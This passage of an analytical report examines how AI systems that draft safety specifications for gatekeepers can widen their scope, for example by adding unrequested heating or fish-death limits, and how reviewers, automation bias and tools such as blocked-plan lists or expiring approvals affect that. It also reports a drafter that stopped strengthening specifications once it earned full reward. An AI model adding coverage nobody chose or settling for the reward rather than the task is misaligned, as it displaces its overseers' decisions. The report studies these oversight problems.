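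The experiment altered only the programs' results, so it measured strictness, not scope. Code review is a better guide to scope, because a reviewer must decide which problems are relevant to a change. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that models which reported more imaginary faults also caught more real ones. *CR-Bench* (2026) found a similar tradeoff when a reviewing agent reflected on its work to find more defects. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), two setups found 23% to 29% of the known faults, but only 7% to 8% of their comments matched one. The paper's own, more selective system found 12% to 20% of the faults, and 25% to 38% of its comments matched one.

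*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) sorted the false alarms by what they were about, classing 15 as demanding more than the original request and 17 as going beyond the purpose of the change. The second figure is uncertain because the people classifying the alarms often disagreed about it at first. Still, these 17, in which reviewers looking for faults found some outside their job, are the closest thing in this research to a drafter adding a heating limit to a request about overloads.

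#### When the score measures agreement with people

Developers could instead reward a drafter for agreeing with specifications that people have written, but how they define agreement matters a great deal. *Re:Form* (2025) rewards a specification that is at least as strong as the reference, so a drafter isn't penalized for requiring more. Under that rule, the battery company's drafter could add a limit on cold homes to a reference about overloads and still receive the full reward.

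Huang and colleagues tested a reward of this kind and found that it did little to encourage models to write stronger specifications. One of their programs reports whether an item is in a list. The reference specification required only that the item be there whenever the program reports finding it, so a program that always answered "not found" would have satisfied it. A model trained against references added a requirement about the first item in the list. This made its specification stronger than the reference and earned the full reward, so further requirements would not have increased its reward. A model trained to reject wrong results wrote the complete condition for every item. With the largest models they tested, training against references reduced the share of wrong results rejected from 18.2% to 17.6%, while training to reject wrong results raised it to 24.3%.

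A score could also penalise any addition to the reference or omission from it. This would probably be the best way to keep a gatekeeper's scope where people had set it, as long as the references came from similar systems whose scope someone had considered carefully. A drafter trained on specifications for regions where nobody heats with electricity would learn to leave heating out, and might do so even for a company whose customers depend on electric heating. A drafter trained on references from nuclear power stations might instead add requirements that no one had chosen for a local battery.

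## Whether human reviewers can keep the scope fixed

An AI drafter's text has no effect until somebody approves it, whatever the drafter learned in training. This suggests an institutional view of scope growth, in which the organisations that use a gatekeeper are responsible whenever its scope widens, and the drafter only proposes more than they would have written themselves.

This view is strong because the changes it relies on don't require an AI system with goals. An engineer no longer has to spend days writing a new clause, so one can be added even if nobody wants it badly. A reviewer who finds the clause reasonable can approve it in ten minutes, but rejecting it may take longer because the reviewer has to explain why the risk doesn't matter. Ammann hopes that formal modelling will become less laborious and spread to many more fields, in which case the work of writing clauses would hold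 back fewer organisations.

AI drafting also changes who gets blamed for an omission. When engineers wrote specifications by hand, most omissions were oversights. Once an AI has proposed a clause, leaving it out is a reviewer's decision, and investigators will trace it to that reviewer if the harm then occurs. A reviewer who approves an unnecessary clause runs much less risk, since few people will ever hear about the plans it blocked.

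Research on government agencies supports part of this account. The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials seek larger budgets, which gives them a reason to welcome new duties. But the political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *Bureaucracy* (1989), thought agencies cared more about autonomy and often refused duties that might embarrass them, as when J. Edgar Hoover long kept the FBI out of drug enforcement. A company's safety team could feel both pressures, because a wider gatekeeper makes the team more important but also answerable for more outcomes. Mission creep is therefore possible but not inevitable, and depends largely on how reviewers treat the drafts they receive.

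### How people review AI-written work

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system didn't point out. A specification reviewer who approves a clause that nobody needs makes an error of commission, which widens the gatekeeper's scope. Failing to notice that a clause is missing is an error of omission and doesn't widen the scope.

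In the experiment closest to a reviewer's situation, 2,784 participants checked annotations suggested by an AI system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. This fits the institutional view well, because approving a clause usually takes less effort than contesting it.

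Other results are less alarming. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. But they had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which a specification reviewer normally hasn't done. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission.

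People can be biased against AI too. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes German experiments in which evaluators preferred texts labeled as human-written, even when the label was false. So reviewers who know an AI system wrote a specification might read it more critically.

Careful review can also find errors that proofs miss. In *AuXSpec* (2026), people checked 300 formalised programming problems. Only reviewers found nine of the 14 known specification errors, and each of those nine had already passed a proof against the wrong statement. These reviewers could compare each specification with what the program was supposed to do, but a reviewer looking for unnecessary clauses often has no such reference.

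### When approval only ratifies the drafter's choice

An approved clause can count as scope growth even if the term covers only changes that nobody in authority decided on. A signature shows only that the reviewer didn't object. If the reviewer would have signed a draft without the clause just as readily, the reviewer merely ratified the drafter's choice.

In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) distinguish between cases where the user, the system or both shaped the intention that a system acts on. They note that a system can shape it just by silently filling in a default. They reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and found that these systems rarely track who contributed what. A record of approvals has the same gap if it gives the reviewer's name and the date but not the source of each clause.

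This makes it hard to separate intrinsic from institutional growth, because growth depends on both how many outcomes the drafter proposes and what share the organisation accepts. A specification gains two outcomes a year if the drafter proposes 40 and reviewers accept 5%, or if the drafter proposes four and reviewers accept half. In both cases, halving either the number of proposals or the acceptance rate would halve the growth, so neither the drafter nor the organisation is the sole cause.

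Researchers could learn more by testing whether reviewers would have chosen the same coverage without seeing the draft. Suppose a water company asks for a gatekeeper that will stop an AI-controlled dam from causing floods, and the drafter adds a limit on fish deaths downstream. Researchers could divide 60 of the company's engineers into three groups of 20. One group would read the request and list the outcomes the gatekeeper should cover. Another would choose from ten possible outcomes, with nothing to indicate which of them the drafter had proposed. The third would review the draft as usual. The table gives three possible results for the limit on fish deaths.

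| Listed it unprompted | Chose it from ten outcomes | Approved it in the draft | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 19 | 19 | The engineers would have covered fish anyway |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | The drafter reminded them of something they care about |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | The draft itself produced the approval |

The group with ten outcomes is included because people discover some of their preferences only when they see an option. Without it, a helpful reminder would look the same as undue influence. The other nine outcomes also show whether the engineers choose every outcome.

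If the result resembled the last row, the researchers could repeat the test with a different AI model writing the draft. If only the original model proposes the limit on fish deaths, the addition reflects that model's training. The company's review is also at fault if engineers approve whatever extra outcome a draft contains, and both problems could easily be present.

Nobody seems to have run such a test on specifications. Medical researchers do something similar, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes in a study of pathology. They count the cases in which a person's first judgement was right but the person changed it because of wrong AI output. The dam has no official right answer, so researchers could only count how often people changed their minds.

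The test also suggests that, as a precaution, a company could have its reviewers write their own list of outcomes before they open the draft. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI recommendation when they were asked to decide before seeing it. Reviewers could still accept a good suggestion from the draft, but they would know that it was an addition.

### Ways to show reviewers what a draft means

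Six methods could help people keep a gatekeeper's scope where they set it. The evidence for them is very uneven.

| Method | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Specifications that non-programmers can read | Tested with people, mostly with poor results |
| Concrete examples of what a specification allows | Tested with people on short programming tasks |
| Comparison of independent drafts | Tested on programming problems, without human reviewers |
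| A list of newly blocked plans for every revision | Proposed |
| A closed list of governed outcomes | Proposed for gatekeepers; AI companies use short lists of risks |
| Approvals that expire | Proposed for gatekeepers; governments have tried something similar |

#### Readable specifications

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, designed a formal query language for Ansible, a language for configuring computers. The query language looks like ordinary language but has exact rules. A typical query tells the system to install a program and then make it a particular user's default. The user confirms that the query is right, and a verifier checks AI-written code against it. The verifier can also list choices the query left open, such as who owns a new file, so the user can check those too.

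On 21 tasks, the verifier proved correct code correct in 83% of cases and caught incorrect code in 92%. The study didn't test whether users understand the queries, and it is still unknown whether people would notice an unwanted clause in one.

Tests of how well people understand specifications have had discouraging results. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether every plan that met a given specification would win a simple game of capture the flag. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen and when. Participants were right 45% of the time. The correct answer was yes for half of the specifications, so always answering yes would have scored about 50%.

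The participants leaned towards approval. They usually recognised valid specifications, but they usually missed it when a specification allowed the team to lose. Their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but translating the symbols into indented English text made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable, and found that none had tested this on anyone other than its own authors.

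Training doesn't remove the problem. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied misconceptions about a related language over several years, including among people who already knew it. Participants tended to do better when translating formulas into English than when translating English into formulas. Siu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real things, as a gatekeeper's specification does throughout.

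*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) reports a more hopeful case, but it involved only three legal experts, who wrote a new policy for AI applications in a structured format. They understood the format easily and produced a careful policy, after copying the files into Word to track changes. But the format was much simpler than temporal logic, and the experts were writing their own policy rather than checking an AI system's for surprises.

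#### Concrete examples

People often find it easier to judge a result than a rule. TiCoder, the tool that doubled developers' accuracy in a small study, relies on this by asking users about specific outputs. In an example from Lahiri, a user wants the elements that two lists share. The tool asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user answers no, and the tool discards every program that keeps duplicates.

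Examples can also expose errors that experts miss. Lahiri describes a case in which expert reviewers had labelled an AI-written specification for the same task "strong". The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists but didn't require every shared element to be in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Automated tests revealed the gap by checking the specification against altered results.

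An AI reviewer is a poor replacement for concrete test cases. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that such tests had shown to be wrong.

ARIA's early plans included something similar for physical systems. AI assistants would show reviewers sample trajectories, or simulated sequences of events, for spot checks. Spot checks are harder when a specification contains a probability. If the limit on flooding is 1% a year, neither one simulated flood nor a hundred simulated years without one would show whether the limit is met. Examples should work better for checking which outcomes the specification covers. If the gatekeeper rejects a plan because fish would die, a reviewer doesn't need to understand probability to ask why the gatekeeper considers harm to fish.

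#### Independent drafts

Comparing several drafts of a request reveals only where they differ, and AI-written drafts often share mistakes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines one problem for which eight of 30 AI-written drafts shared one error and only five were correct. Choosing the most common version would have picked a wrong one.

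Their remedy is to make the model express the request in two artificial languages. An algorithm builds both languages from fragments of the model's earlier drafts so that the model can't copy a formula's structure from one to the other. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing.

With GPT-5.4 mini on the harder of two benchmarks, about 50% of the accepted specifications were correct, compared with 28% when the system chose the most common version. But across the models tested, the method accepted a specification for only 30% of the tasks in one benchmark and 9% in the other. When both drafts were wrong on the harder benchmark, they were still wrong in the same way about 6% of the time, down from 10%.

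Disagreement between drafts can be more useful to a reviewer than agreement. One task was to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word, but its description didn't cover the case where the word is empty. For an empty word, the answer was no in eight of ten drafts in one language and yes in all ten drafts in the other. Dai and colleagues point out that only the user can settle such a question, but comparing the drafts at least shows the reviewer that the question exists.

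Councilman and colleagues found a case that this method might miss. They asked six language models for code to copy a file from one location to another, meaning both locations to be on the remote computer. All six wrote code that copied the file from the controlling computer instead, so a reviewer comparing their outputs would have seen no ambiguity. To catch an addition that every model makes, a company would need to compare the models' output with a list written by people.

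### Ways to limit what a revision can change

#### A list of newly blocked plans

Reviewers could also look at a revision's effects. The verifier would check the same collection of plans under the old and new versions, then list every plan that used to pass and now fails. In the battery example, the list for the revision that added the heating limit would contain only plan B, with the reason that it has a 3% chance of interrupting heating. The company would then have to decide whether it wanted the gatekeeper to protect heating even if that meant blocking plan B.

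The list is only as good as the collection of plans. If a new clause blocks a fraction f of all plans, a random sample of n plans will include at least one of them with probability:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a clause blocks 1% of plans, a sample of 100 plans has a 63% chance of revealing it, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. No sample would reveal a clause that blocks nothing today, even though it widens the scope and might block plans next year. The verifier should also list the plans that a revision newly permits, since some could be dangerous.

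Several edits may block a plan together, so the verifier would need to undo them one at a time to find which ones matter. It should also write the explanation itself, because a drafter's summary can mislead. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that programmers may accept detailed, authoritative-looking descriptions of changes without checking them, and that one wrong description can misdirect the rest of the review.

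No one appears to have tested such lists on safety specifications. Lahiri considers formalising changes to programs, as opposed to new programs, one of the field's open problems.

#### A closed list of outcomes

The company could list in advance the outcomes the gatekeeper covers and forbid the drafter from adding any. A simple program could enforce this by rejecting every draft that names an unlisted outcome. The list could also fix the time span and the systems. Fixing the variables too would be risky, because the drafter may need a new variable to predict a listed outcome correctly.

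Reviewers would still have to watch for widened definitions, but a short list gives them fewer to read. A more serious drawback is that the list keeps the scope fixed even when it should grow, so people need a way to add hazards they overlooked.

AI companies already use short lists of risks in their safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that the main companies track three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological threats and automated AI research. But the thresholds that trigger extra precautions differ substantially in scope, so companies can agree on the names of the risks and still have policies that cover different things.

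*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes that the people affected by an AI system vote on the requirements it must meet. They would first elect a small set of measures, as voters elect a committee, and then set a threshold for each using a method based on the median. If five people propose limits of 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 40%, the median is 1%, and the person who asked for 40% can't change it by asking for 90%. Each new use of the system would need its own authorisation.

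Electing a fixed number of measures means that approving a clause is no longer easier than rejecting it, an advantage that isn't needed for the paper's own purposes. If a specification has room for only five outcomes, adding fish deaths means removing something else. But people may want to include an outcome only if its threshold is lenient, and the paper identifies no existing method for choosing measures and thresholds together.

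#### Approvals that expire

An approval could lapse after a year unless somebody renews it. If reviewers added six clauses a year and renewed 80% of the existing ones, the specification would level off at about 30 clauses. If they renewed 98%, it would level off at about 300. Expiry therefore helps only if reviewers sometimes refuse to renew a clause, and automation bias can affect a renewal as much as a first approval.

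American states have tried a similar idea with sunset laws, which close an agency on a set date unless legislators renew it. Colorado passed the first in 1976 and many states followed, but some later dropped theirs, partly because the reviews took so much work. Expiry poses a further problem in a safety specification, because the expired clause may be the one that prevents an accident. It would be safer for the gatekeeper to keep enforcing an expired clause but accept no new clauses until someone has reviewed the expired one.

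### What ARIA has asked for and built

Ammann's May 2026 thesis describes the tools reviewers would need. For elicitation, the tools would help people express goals and assumptions, including knowledge that is hard to put into words or spread across several groups. For auditing, they would bring up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Reviewers should also be able to trace where a choice or change came from, information that Ram and colleagues found missing from most systems.

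The planned database would support this by keeping abandoned versions as well as successful ones. When two edits conflict, it would identify the constraint they violate, not just the lines that differ. A list of newly blocked plans could be a natural addition.

Ammann's plans for stewardship are mostly questions so far. She asks what institutions could keep the technology accountable, auditable and open to challenge after deployment, and how to make choices about risk legitimate to the people they affect. Openness to challenge matters particularly for scope, because the people with the strongest reason to object to an unnecessary clause are those whose plans it blocks, and they may have had no part in the original review.

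ARIA has funded some of this work. ARIA (2024) offered social scientists and lawyers £3.4 million for projects of up to 18 months, starting in March 2025. It chose six teams, including one at the AI & Democracy Foundation that works on deliberation about specifications and one at the University of Warwick that studies how to combine people's safety preferences. The Warwick project has supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on collective consent.

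The software is at an early stage. The technology company HASH leads the programme's research on how people and AI systems work together. One of its tools, *Brunch*, asks a user questions about a rough idea and turns the answers into a structured specification, with separate phases for design, requirements and acceptance criteria. HASH describes Brunch as immature and doesn't yet recommend using it. In another project, an AI assistant turns written descriptions into Petri nets, which are process diagrams that a computer can run and check. HASH argues that this lets the assistant find and correct its own mistakes. Those checks can show that a diagram is consistent, but not that it covers what the user wanted.

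ARIA is still building and testing the wider toolkit, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. When Dalrymple announced the change of direction in November 2025, he wanted the toolkit to support high-quality human oversight, but he also wanted AI systems to be able to extend it. Reviewers may therefore come to depend on AI-written tools to see what an AI-written draft has changed.
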